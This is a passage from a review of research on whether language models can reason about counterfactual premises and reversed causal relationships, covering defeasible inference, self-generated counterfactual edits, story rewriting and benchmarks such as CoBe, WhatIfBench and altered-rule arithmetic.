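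Here cᵢ and eⱼ are the lists for the i-th word of the cause and the j-th word of the effect. Their cosine measures their similarity, and the weights aᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, determine how much each pair counts. For "Fire starts" and "House burns", the pair "fire" and "burns" scores 0.82, "starts" and "burns" scores 0.72, and the weighted total is 0.72. If the cause becomes "Fire does not start", those pairs remain strongly associated, but the weights shift to other pairs and the total drops to 0.25.

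During training, ordinary cause-effect pairs had a target score of 0.7. The target rose to 1.0 when the cause came with an explanation of the link and fell to 0.2 when it came with an opposite explanation written by ChatGPT. Unrelated pairs had a target of 0. On δ-CAUSAL, the score correctly rose for 84.6% of supporters and fell for 75.8% of defeaters. CEQ, an older measure based on which words occur together, did about as well on supporters (83.1%) but got only 17.5% of defeaters right, because it tended to rise whatever text was added.

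CESAR has no negative scores to represent a reversal. If reconstruction money made an earthquake good for a country's economy, the score might well be high, because the words would still be closely related.

Cui and colleagues had three language-processing experts judge answers written by people and by GPT-3.5. The experts accepted 94.5% of the human-written defeaters and 83.8% of GPT-3.5's. The gap was smaller for supporters, at 92.7% and 88.2%. GPT-3.5 sometimes just denied the effect. In the earthquake example, this would mean writing that the economy did not decline. Measuring word overlap with the human answers would have been a poor substitute for expert judgement, because it penalises good defeaters that are missing from those answers. GPT-3.5 scored below BART, a much smaller model, on most of these overlap measures.

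### Explaining an unlikely outcome

*UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) requires the model to make a surprising outcome likely, whereas a defeater only has to cast doubt on the expected one. In one item, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and really dislikes it, and the surprising outcome is that Cameron wants to stay and eat more. In a sample explanation, Cameron stays to avoid disappointing a partner who was excited about sharing the meal.

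The collection has 20,947 pairs of contexts and outcomes. Most of the outcomes are wrong answers from existing multiple-choice tests of common sense, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Crowd workers wrote 41,711 explanations, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote others. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 expand the workers' explanations and, as a control, some of its own. In another item, the electricity fails as a band begins to play, and the outcome is that people danced in the well-lit room. The crowd worker wrote, "Suddenly, they found the light switch." In GPT-4's own explanation, somebody in the audience lit the room with a powerful flashlight while the band played acoustically. In its expansion of the worker's explanation, the band's manager found the circuit breaker by flashlight and restored the power.

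Raters compared each kind of explanation with GPT-4's own on 500 items about social situations and 500 short stories. They could also rate the two as equally good or equally bad, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

| Explanation compared with GPT-4's | Social situations: better / worse | Short stories: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-written | 31% / 32% | 19% / 43% |
| Crowd-written, expanded by GPT-4 | 43% / 20% | 28% / 23% |
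| GPT-4's, expanded by GPT-4 | 34% / 21% | 26% / 28% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the crowd contributed variety and GPT-4 contributed detail. The combination also compared more favorably with GPT-4 alone on the least likely outcomes, where good ideas are presumably hardest to find.

Length may explain part of the combination's advantage. The combined explanations averaged 78 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 38 for GPT-4's explanations of the stories and 26 for its explanations of the social situations. Expanding GPT-4's own explanations did not lengthen them in the same way, so that control does not rule out an effect of length. The workers had also received fuller instructions than GPT-4. When Zhao and colleagues gave both the same instructions, the combination still led on social situations (44% to 21%), but the two were about equal on the stories (35% to 34%).

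The explanation about Cameron's partner would not count as a reversal context. Someone with a partner to please will stay whether or not they like sushi, so the partner weakens the link between liking food and eating more of it, and may remove it. To reverse the link, disliking the sushi has to be the reason for eating more. For example, Cameron might habitually eat any food he dislikes until he gets used to it, and leave after a few bites when he likes something. Zhao and colleagues did not ask for reversals, and their raters had no reason to reward them.

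### Unlikely hypotheses, including for brain scans

Doctors who have settled on a diagnosis tend to look for evidence that confirms it. With this in mind, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Less Likely Brainstorming*, trained models to suggest hypotheses that people would consider relevant but less likely. Given the premise "Tom goes to the gym every day", a suitable hypothesis is that Tom gets a promotion from a manager who saw him there. The model only has to produce the unlikely hypothesis, not the circumstances that would make it likely.

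BART still produced likely hypotheses about half the time when trained only on unlikely ones. Tang and colleagues therefore added two penalties in a method they call Brainstorm. One applies when the model gives a hypothesis too high a probability under the wrong label, "likely" or "less likely". The other pushes the model's internal representation of a request towards the right kind of answer and away from the wrong kind. They compared Brainstorm with Quark, which rewards a model whenever a separate classifier labels its output "less likely".

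On ART, a collection of short narratives, the classifier accepted 57% of the outputs from the plainly trained model, 79% from Brainstorm and 86% from Quark. Human raters, who read 100 items and had more categories to choose from, judged the outputs less favorably.

| Human rating | Plain training | Brainstorm | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less likely, as requested | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Contradicts the input | 23% | 41% | 51% |
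| Likely | 42% | 21% | 15% |
| Repetitive or irrelevant | 20% | 18% | 14% |

Most of the apparent improvement consisted of contradictions. The simplest way to write one is to add "not", which turns "Lisa went laptop shopping" into "Lisa didn't go laptop shopping". Of Quark's 100 hypotheses, 43 contained "didn't" or "not", compared with 10 for each of the other models. The classifier scored such sentences highly, and Quark's training made them common. Anyone who uses an automatic judge to train a model to write reversal contexts also risks getting mere denials.

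For the brain-scan version, Tang and colleagues used reports from one medical centre. They searched the reports for phrases such as "likely represents" to find interpretations the radiologists considered likely or unlikely, and trained models to write unlikely interpretations from a description of the findings. A neurologist graded 480 interpretations for 30 sets of findings without knowing which came from the original reports.

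The neurologist judged 93% of the radiologists' interpretations relevant but less likely, as requested. The same was true of 83% of the interpretations from a version of Brainstorm adapted to this data, and 85% of those from a model with ordinary training on both kinds of interpretation. Brainstorm's suggestions were less obvious, with 33% rated a medium match for the findings, against 22% for the ordinary model. Tang and colleagues regard these as the "outside-the-box" suggestions they wanted. One neurologist's grades cannot show whether such suggestions would improve diagnosis.

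These are small models by the standards of 2026. In *Counter-Hypothesis Generation*, Abdolmaleki, Maladry and colleagues (2026) tested two much stronger ones, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025 and both trained to reason at length before answering. In their task, the model receives a changed context and has to write a plausible hypothesis consistent with it. A human expert annotated the test set. They report that both models still had "notable limitations", so the difficulty is not confined to models of GPT-3.5's generation. However, the task is closer to working out the consequences of a changed premise than to inventing one, and a model could be better at one than the other.

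### Edits that should change the model's own verdict

In another group of experiments, the model gives a verdict on a text, edits the text so that its verdict should change, and then judges the edited version. Researchers study these edited texts, called *self-generated counterfactuals*, mainly as explanations. For example, a model might rate a patient as at high risk of heart disease and generate the explanation that it would have rated the patient as low-risk with a blood pressure of 110. If that explanation is true, a doctor learns something about how the model decides.

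*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gives an example from school mathematics. Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then adds enough gummy worms to double the total. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 16. Told to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which gives (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25. When given its revised problem as a new question, the model answered 26.

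Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six collections of texts. They counted an edit as valid if the model's verdict on it matched the target verdict. They checked this once in a fresh conversation and once in a conversation that included the original verdict and the request for an edit. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of valid edits in the fresh conversation, then the share with the earlier exchange included.

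| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Mistral Small 24B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 13% / 61% | 6% / 85% | 0% / 86% | 3% / 54% |
| Guessing income from census data | 67% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 99% | 34% / 50% |
| Decisions such as granting a loan | 90% / 77% | 84% / 67% | 84% / 90% | 84% / 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94% / 86% | 99% / 99% | 98% / 99% | 92% / 54% |

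In a fresh conversation, the models disagreed with their own edits at least 87% of the time in mathematics and at most 8% on film reviews. The mathematics edits had to be more exact, since the edited problem had to produce one particular number, while an edited review only had to switch from one of two labels to the other. The models also had to answer the mathematics problems without showing their working, so some of the mismatches probably come from arithmetic errors rather than bad edits.

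The second figures show why the model needs to give its final verdict in a fresh conversation. The answer to a jelly-bean problem does not depend on earlier messages, yet Mistral Small's agreement with its own edits rose from 0% to 86% when it could see the target number, most likely because it repeated that number. On film reviews, DeepSeek-R1's agreement fell from 92% to 54%, which copying the target cannot explain. The model may have stuck to its first verdict.

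An early version of the paper states that the smaller model in each family tended to produce more valid edits, but in its figures the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and tied in one. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models did clearly better. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12 percentage point increase in how often the model's edit changed its own verdict.

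Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence for the verdict, and larger models did better on this too. When they told models to identify the decisive words first and edit only those, the edits became smaller and agreed better with the human markings. These explanations looked better but were less accurate about the model, because the edits changed the verdict less often.

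These edits can change a model's verdict without reversing a relationship. For example, a model that predicts a big harvest after a wet spring can change its verdict by making the spring dry. The experiments test whether a model can predict how its own text will affect its judgement, which should be easier to predict than another reader's.

### Edits that overshoot or fall short

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can make the smallest edit that changes a verdict, since a large enough edit will change almost any verdict. The tests used cases simple enough to list in full. One set consisted of 1,600 houses, covering every combination of 1 to 5 bedrooms, 1 to 4 bathrooms, 1 to 4 floors and 20 floor areas from 500 to 10,000 square feet. The model judged whether each house would sell for more than $1.5 million, so the researchers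 could look up the most similar house with the opposite verdict.

They measured how far an edit went beyond that house:

excess distance = d(original, edit) − d(original, nearest house with the opposite verdict)

The distance d is the average change in the four features, with each change measured as a fraction of that feature's range. If adding 1,000 square feet to a house with 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 2 floors and 3,000 square feet would be enough to change the verdict, the distance for that change is about 0.03. If the model instead raises all four features to their maximums, the distance is about 0.64 and the excess is 0.62.

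Models often did this. When asked to edit a house so that they would judge it to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house in the set 46% of the time. Such an answer shows only that the model considers very large houses expensive. All of o3's edits changed its verdict, but the average excess distance was 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for a similar set of heart patients.

Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest edit that would change the verdict and explained how they measured size. The models now changed too little. On a third set, in which the models guessed people's incomes from age and education, the average share of edits that succeeded fell from 97% to 36%. For o3 it fell to around 40%, although its successful edits were almost as small as possible. None of the seven models, which also included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, found an edit of the smallest possible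 size more than 32% of the time on any set.

The models may fail because they do not predict their own verdicts. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of a DeepSeek-R1 model's written reasoning. None considered what verdict the model would give on the edited house, and many were written as if another system would decide. However, a prompt that told the model to predict its own verdicts raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures of the best models, since o3 always chose the nearest of four houses when asked directly. Unstable verdicts do not explain them either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording.

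Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, which seems to conflict with Kalyvas and colleagues' finding that larger models did better. However, the studies covered different ranges of model size: the openly available models in Mayne and colleagues' study all had at least 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues included models as small as 1 billion. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close an edit stayed to the original, without knowing whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their results are from September 2026, but the models date from 2024, so neither study provides much evidence about the strongest models now in use.

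A model can make both kinds of error when it invents a world. It overshoots if it turns Orrin into a permanent swamp, and it stops short of the turning point in the clay-plain equation if it makes the soil only slightly damp.

### Counterexamples that a program can check

Some invented contexts can be checked without a judge. People who think first of positive numbers expect a larger number to have a larger square. This relationship reverses among negative numbers, since −2 is larger than −3 but has a smaller square (4 instead of 9). A model that answers "negative numbers" has supplied a reversal context, which a few lines of code can test on any number of pairs. A short proof can show that the reversal holds for all negative numbers, including fractions.

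The same approach works for claims about programs. Suppose an online shop charges £10 per item for orders of up to nine items and £8 per item for larger orders. The claim that ordering more never costs less is then false, because nine items cost £90 and ten cost £80. Running the shop's pricing code will confirm this. A tester can generate thousands of such price lists, each with the discount starting at a different quantity, so that no model can have seen the answer before.

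Checks like this distinguish errors that can't be told apart from the model's own verdict alone. In the jelly-bean example, checking with a calculator shows that the model made two mistakes: it wrote a problem whose answer is 22, then solved it as 26. If it had happened to answer 25, the edit would have counted as valid even though the problem was still wrong.

Mechanical checks have limits. A single counterexample refutes a claim that something always holds, but it does not reverse the relationship. In the shop, a tenth item lowers the bill, but an eleventh raises it again. A model that can run code may also find the discount by trying every order size, without understanding why the bill falls. Or it could repeat a well-known counterexample from a textbook. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where it gives 41 × 41.

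### Recalling an exception or working one out

The same doubt applies to contexts written in prose, such as the stock answer that Orrin drains badly. One test is to withhold information that a reasoned answer would need. Rudinger and colleagues trained a version of GPT2-XL that saw the hypothesis but not the premise. For descriptions of scenes, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 64% for the full model. For everyday events, the rates were 60% and 62%, so the full model had made little use of the event it was meant to reason about. Hiding the premise from raters can also make a bad answer look good. Of the reduced model's sentences about scenes, 12% passed when raters saw only the hypothesis but failed once they saw the premise as well.

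A model can also score well by imitating the style of human-written defeaters. A classifier that saw only the added sentence, without the premise or the hypothesis, could tell defeaters from supporters 65% to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for always giving the more common answer. Human-written defeaters evidently have recognisable features, and a model trained to imitate them can learn those features along with, or instead of, the reasoning behind them.

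Asking a model to explain its answer may not show whether it reasoned or recalled. In *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2021) trained a model to explain why an added fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion, and it mostly produced trivial reasons. Current models write far better explanations, but they may be recalling those along with the facts. A failure to explain is not conclusive either, since many people know that penguins cannot fly but would struggle to say why.

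A more demanding test would rule out the familiar exception and check whether the model's explanation changes. Suppose the request states that Orrin's farmers grow their wheat in deep gravel, which drains within minutes. If the model still writes about waterlogged roots, it is reciting the familiar exception. An explanation that rain washes the fertiliser out of the gravel before the wheat can use it would take the new fact into account, because fast drainage makes that loss so severe. The tester could then give the model only its own passage in a new conversation and ask what would happen if the farmers switched to a fertiliser that releases its nutrients slowly instead of dissolving in rain. If the mechanism in the passage is the only thing that makes rain harmful, more rain should now do much less damage, and a model that can reason from the passage should predict this.

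## Experiments in which the model works out a whole altered world

*Premise drift* means sliding back to real-world assumptions partway through an answer about an altered world. For example, suppose that wet springs shrink the wheat harvest in the invented district of Orrin. A model writing the district's history might state this rule in the first paragraph, then describe a long drought that starved the town, even though nothing in the history has changed the rule. A one-word answer leaves little room for drift, so researchers look for it by changing one thing about the world and having the model write out many of the consequences.

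### Rewriting the end of a story

In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) replaced the second sentence of five-sentence stories and had a model rewrite the last three, changing as little as possible. In one story, Pierre loves Halloween and dresses as a vampire, with a black cape and white face paint. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, the model should remove the cape, and a brown sweater would suit him better, but he should still love Halloween. The model has to work out which details depend on his being a vampire and leave the rest unchanged.

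Crowd workers wrote 29,849 new endings, which make up the TimeTravel dataset. Qin and colleagues then tested 14 variants of GPT and GPT-2, and raters scored 100 endings from each on a scale from 1 to 3. The table compares human endings with those from two variants of the medium-sized GPT-2.

| Who wrote the ending | Respects the new sentence | Stays relevant to the old plot |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.52 | 2.55 |
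| GPT-2, without seeing the old ending | 2.07 | 1.79 |
| GPT-2, trained on human rewrites | 1.82 | 2.62 |

Training on human rewrites mostly taught the model to keep the old plot. In one story, Rob trips over another player during a soccer match, apologises, and goes on to play the best game of his life. In the new sentence, Rob was learning the guitar instead. The trained model wrote that he tripped over the guitar during the song, apologised, and played the best song of his life.

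This copying raised automatic scores. A good new ending shares most of its words with the old one, so a model that changes almost nothing overlaps heavily with the human answers. On BLEU, a common measure of overlap, a trained GPT model scored 80 and people scored 65. Across 800 endings, BLEU scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.18) with raters' judgments of how well the ending fit the new sentence.

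Newer models can make the same mistake after similar training. In an item printed in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Kimmy's plane to Paris crashes, killing everyone on board. A fine-tuned version of the open model Olmo still had her touring museums and shopping. Without fine-tuning, Olmo wrote an explanation that nobody was left to see the museums instead of an ending. *DTO* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, with no special training, scored 7 on a version of BLEU, against 35 for a model fine-tuned on TimeTravel. The measure rewards copying, so GPT-4o may have scored lower because it copied less.

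### Changing only what the edit affects

*CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, uses the death of President Kennedy to show that a request to rewrite a text can mean two different things. The example text states that Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, that Lee Harvey Oswald shot him, and that Oswald probably acted alone. If Oswald does not shoot and everything else about the day stays fixed, there is no second gunman and Kennedy lives. But someone who knows that Kennedy died, and then learns that Oswald did not shoot him, will conclude that somebody else did.

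The first answer edits the scenario counterfactually. The second is text that merely goes with the altered condition, which Raghavan and colleagues call *associational generation*. Let A be 1 if Oswald shoots, B be 1 if Kennedy lives, and C be 1 if somebody else shoots. If T is the resulting text, the counterfactual edit is a draw from

P(T with A set to 0 | A = 1, B = 0, C = 0)

and the associational text is a draw from

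P(T | A = 0, B = 0).

In the first expression, the facts to the right of the bar describe what really happened, including the absence of a second gunman, and the edit is then applied to that situation. This task belongs to the third of Pearl's levels. In the second expression, Oswald's not shooting is one of the facts, and the text has to account for it, which is a task at the first level.

CoBe has 2,377 questions about short scenarios, averaging 38 words. Each comes with a list of facts that should stay the same and a list of facts that should change. An answer also has to get its connecting words right (a "because" may need to become a "despite") and move any quantities in the right direction. Any error makes the whole answer wrong.

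GPT-5.4 Pro got 55.7% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. The best of five smaller open models, Gemma 27B, got 48.5%. Three wordings of the request produced nearly the same results. The models' most common mistake was to change something that the edit could not have affected.

In one item, a professor has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on his way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked to rewrite the evening with music, Gemini made the sky clear. In another, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone and schedules an operation. When asked to have him recommend physiotherapy instead, Claude removed the fracture. The expected answer kept the fracture and had the medical staff object to the decision.

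Claude's version describes the kind of patient who usually gets physiotherapy. A model could treat Orrin's clay the same way. If it has to rewrite a story about a wet spring and a poor harvest so that the spring is dry, it should keep the clay and make the harvest better. A model that instead writes what usually goes with a dry spring will add cracked earth and a failed crop.

Some of the answers that CoBe counts as wrong are defensible. In one item, the narrator hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. GPT was told to make parking plentiful and had the narrator leave after sunrise. According to the answer key, the departure time should not change because the ceremony is still in the morning, but the scarce parking looks like a reason for leaving so early. Other items change an outcome, as in "had the alloy not fractured". In the answer key, the steel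 is still brittle but doesn't fracture, whereas Claude gave the steel less carbon, as many people would.

The scoring was also strict. Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge, and Raghavan and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 answers from one model with the majority view of three experts. Claude and the expert majority disagreed on 23, and in 21 of those Claude had rejected an answer that the experts accepted. The published figures imply that the experts accepted 67 answers and Claude 48. Raghavan and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's wider subject knowledge and stricter grammar. The experts were unanimous on only 65 answers, so some items have no clear verdict.

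### When the premise is only a character's belief

A story can mention a premise without making it true. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, gave four models 20 statements, half conspiracy theories and half fantasies such as "Unicorns exist". For each statement, they asked for a 500-word story in which it was true. Mistral-7B-OpenOrca mostly wrote about worlds where the statement was false and one person believed it. That person turned out to be right in some stories, but in others the belief was never confirmed.

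GPT-3.5 often did little more than mention the statement. In its story about a conspiracy theory on immigration, a man asserts the theory at a town meeting, and his neighbours argue and then vote on whether to support him. The theory never becomes true in the story's world. This may be due more to training against spreading hateful claims than to difficulty imagining other worlds.

GPT-4 Turbo and a small open model called Zephyr did better. They were also the two most consistent of the nine models that Khatun and Brown tested on 885 statements in several wordings. But a story can state its premise as fact and still contradict it in the details. In Zephyr's story about an Earth that is an infinite plane, researchers collect evidence "from all corners of the globe". They also find that the stars' positions vary with latitude, which is what people on a sphere would see.

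Khatun and Brown report that the fantasy stories all had the same plot, in which nobody believes in unicorns until somebody finds one. One sample they print is an exception, since its shape-shifting medicine men live openly among their people from the start. A discovery plot satisfies the request but lets the writer skip most of the work of inventing a world. If the unicorn appears near the end, the writer never has to decide what unicorns eat or whether farmers fence them out. These findings rest on two researchers' reading of stories by models from 2023, without counts of how often each problem occurred.

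### Keeping a long story consistent

More recent tests use much longer stories. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts, then used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for contradictions. GPT-5 averaged 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.52. Contradictions about the invented world, such as broken rules or impossible geography, were rarer still, at 0.003 per 10,000 words for GPT-5 and 0.043 for Claude. Stories that broke one of their own core rules established the rule, on average, 24% of the way through and broke it at 39%.

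The true rates are uncertain because the checker makes mistakes. When Li and colleagues had another model plant 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories, the checker found 55% of them. It can also raise false alarms. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers of 36 stories confirmed only four of the eight types of error that the checker flagged. Human readers are also an unreliable standard, since two professional novelists found just 17% of the planted contradictions.

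A model that rarely contradicts itself may still be unable to sustain a reversal. These models mostly chose their own facts, and a story set in a world much like ours has no strange rule to break. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models revert to what they already know. Some of its worlds start from existing plays and then branch away from the plot, so a model that remembers the original might slip back into it. Across 12 models, these worlds scored 83.5 for consistency, against 82.1 and 78.1 for two groups of worlds taken from simulations, so familiar plots did not detectably reduce consistency. Across all three groups, the first contradiction in stories that became inconsistent came at around the tenth step.

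The most exact check is to have a program calculate what should happen. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the starting state of a simulated world and had them predict how it would change. A prediction counted only if it named both the thing that changed and its new value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.24 and 0.72 with the detailed rules and between 0.03 and 0.15 with only a general description.

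Part of that collapse was unavoidable, because nobody can calculate an exact value from a vague description. The models were better at predicting which rules would take effect (0.28 to 0.50). But even with detailed rules, their average score fell from 0.68 for the nearest stretch of time to 0.44 for the furthest. In another version, the models acted in the world and saw the true result after each step. Without the detailed rules, their scores in this version stayed almost level, going from 0.43 to 0.39. A model writing a history of Orrin gets no such corrections, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

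Chen and colleagues also had the models themselves keep the record of a world as a story unfolded. The models met 68% of the cause-and-effect requirements on average when they started with the world's objects and abilities ready-made, and 36% when they started with only a map and had to build the rest.

### Open-ended questions with no single right answer

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested whether models can trace the consequences of a premise when many answers would be acceptable. They collected 611 candidate questions from sites such as Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and *xkcd*'s What If, and kept 220 for their benchmark, WhatIfBench. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 combine the two. One example in the paper is "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" A good answer might discuss the slower spread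 of the mobile internet, or the portable devices people would have used instead.

Their scoring method, PRISM, has two parts. For the *process score*, GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into separate claims and lists the links between them. It then takes each causal link and decides whether the answer states it clearly, with a strict yes or no:

process score = supported causal links ÷ all causal links

For the *rubric score*, GPT-5.4 marks the answer from 1 to 10 on each of n criteria written for that question. The criteria cover matters such as keeping to the premise, explaining mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. If the marks are s₁ to sₙ,

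rubric score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ 10n

and the final score is the average of the two. For a question about American women flying combat missions in the Second World War, one answer got marks of 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5. Its rubric score was therefore 25 ÷ 50, or 50%.

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
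| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

All six models had higher process scores on science and technology than on history and society. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 73 and 57. The same models got between 90% and 93% on IfQA, an older set of short questions with a false presupposition and a fixed answer. The two scales are not comparable, but the rankings also differ. Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA and fifth on WhatIfBench.

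### Where the weak answers went wrong

Wang and colleagues classified the faults in answers with a final score below 60. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers in this group that had each fault, and an answer could have several.

| Model | Premise drift | Missing mechanism | Missing causal links | Rubric requirements unmet | Broken chain of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
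| GPT-5.5 | 14.5 | 18.8 | 49.3 | 15.9 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3 | 34.9 | 60.6 | 27.5 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8 | 47.8 | 61.9 | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 | 41.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.8 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 66.5 | 46.8 | 48.7 |

In the smartphone example, premise drift might mean that people in the altered world still order taxis through a phone app. A causal link is missing if the answer goes from "no smartphones" to "stronger local newspapers" without explaining how one leads to the other. Missing links were the most common fault for every model. However, they lower the process score, so a group of low-scoring answers was bound to contain many of them.

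The percentages also make premise drift look more common than it was, because they count only the weak answers. Judging from the rounded figures, GPT-5.5 most likely had 69 weak answers out of 220, and GLM-5.1 had 158. Premise drift would then affect about 5% of all of GPT-5.5's answers, 15% of Claude's and 22% to 28% of the other models', not counting any drift in answers that scored 60 or more.

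### How far to trust the scores

As a judge, GPT-5.4 might favour GPT-5.5, a model from the same company. When Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the ranking was identical and no model's final score moved by more than 1.57 points. GPT-5.5 gained slightly, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost a fraction of a point. PRISM's final scores correlated at 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between the human scorers.

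Answer length made little difference to the score. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 with the ordinary prompt, 65.2 when it wrote longer answers and 65.6 when it wrote shorter ones. Answers that only restated the question scored 6, close to the rubric's minimum of 5.

Better prompts helped only a little. The most effective, CausalCoT, has the model write out a *chain of thought* (reasoning steps before the answer), and it raised GPT-5.5's final score by 2.6 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the rubric score. The average process score barely changed, but it rose by 11 points on history and society and fell by 9 on science and technology. Wang and colleagues do not explain these shifts, which are a reason not to read too much into small differences in the process score.

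A more serious limitation, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the process score measures whether an answer states a causal link, not whether the link is true. If a history of Orrin included the sentence "The wet spring filled the granaries, so bread was cheap," it would earn full process marks for its explicit causal links, even though it contradicts the premise. Only the rubric can catch such contradictions. An answer can also lose process marks for leaving out a step that any reader would supply.

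Another problem is that the models were scored against rubrics they never saw. The question about women pilots stipulates that they flew in combat, but one criterion was whether the answer explained how American society came to allow it. The answer got 3 out of 10 for leaving this out. Another criterion included comparisons with Soviet women pilots. The models were prompted to answer "carefully and directly", so a low rubric score may mean that a model wrote a shorter essay than the rubric's author had in mind. Changing the judge does not fix this, because both judges used the same rubrics.

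WhatIfBench is indirect evidence about reversals, because few of its questions reverse a relationship. Most remove something from history, add something to it, or change a physical condition. The questions also have no default versions, so we can't calculate a reversal gap or compare the models' performance with how they would do on equally broad questions about the real world. Wang and colleagues do not report how well people answer the questions.

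### Three consequences of rain in Orrin

Testers could look for drift more directly by stating a reversal and asking about increasingly indirect consequences. Suppose the prompt states that in the district of Orrin, rain stunts wheat and people eat only the wheat grown there. Everything else is as usual.

| Question | Answer that follows from the premise | Answer with premise drift |
|---|---|---|
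| Forecasters expect a wet spring. Should a merchant sell stored wheat now or after the harvest? | After the harvest, when wheat will be scarce | Now, before a big harvest lowers the price |
| Two wheat fields differ only in that a ridge shelters one of them from half the rain. Which costs more? | The sheltered field | The field that gets more rain |
| Orrin has three dry springs in a row. What does it run short of? | Water and hay | Bread |

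The merchant's decision is two steps from the premise, since rain shrinks the harvest and a small harvest raises the price. The second question doesn't mention a harvest, and a model that drifts back to real-world assumptions would give an answer that sounds like ordinary advice about farmland. A model that handled the merchant correctly could still get the second question wrong.

The third question is the hardest because the model has to apply the reversal only to wheat. People still drink and grass still needs rain, so the wells run low and the cattle go hungry while the granaries are full. The drifted answer is the famine from the start of this section, a likely error because so many real droughts have caused famine. The opposite error is over-reversal, in which the model extends the reversal to grass and writes that the pastures flourished. A model that reverses only the wheat relationship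 might infer that hay and wheat now fail in opposite years, so a careful farmer in Orrin would grow both.

The third question is worth asking twice, once in a new conversation and once as part of a long history of the district. If the model answers wrongly both times, it probably cannot work out the consequence. If it answers wrongly only in the history, it can make the inference but stops applying the premise as it writes. In that case, repeating the rule about rain just before the history reaches the dry springs should restore the correct answer.

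## Tasks that change a familiar rule

Nobody can look up the price of a sheltered wheat field in Orrin, so a tester who asks about it has to justify the answer key. Altering a rule of arithmetic, chess or programming avoids this problem because everyone who follows the new rule correctly gets the same answer. The familiar version of the rule also serves as the default condition.

One such task is addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10, meaning one nine and no units. To add 27 and 45, we start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three units, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 73. (In base 10, the two numbers are 25 and 41, and their sum is 66.) A model that ignores the change of base will answer 72, which is a prior-consistent error.

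### Eleven tasks in two versions

Wu and colleagues gave 11 tasks of this kind to four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2. Each task had a default version and at least one changed version. The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step. The last column gives its score on the comprehension check.

| Task | Change | Default | Changed | Check |
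|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
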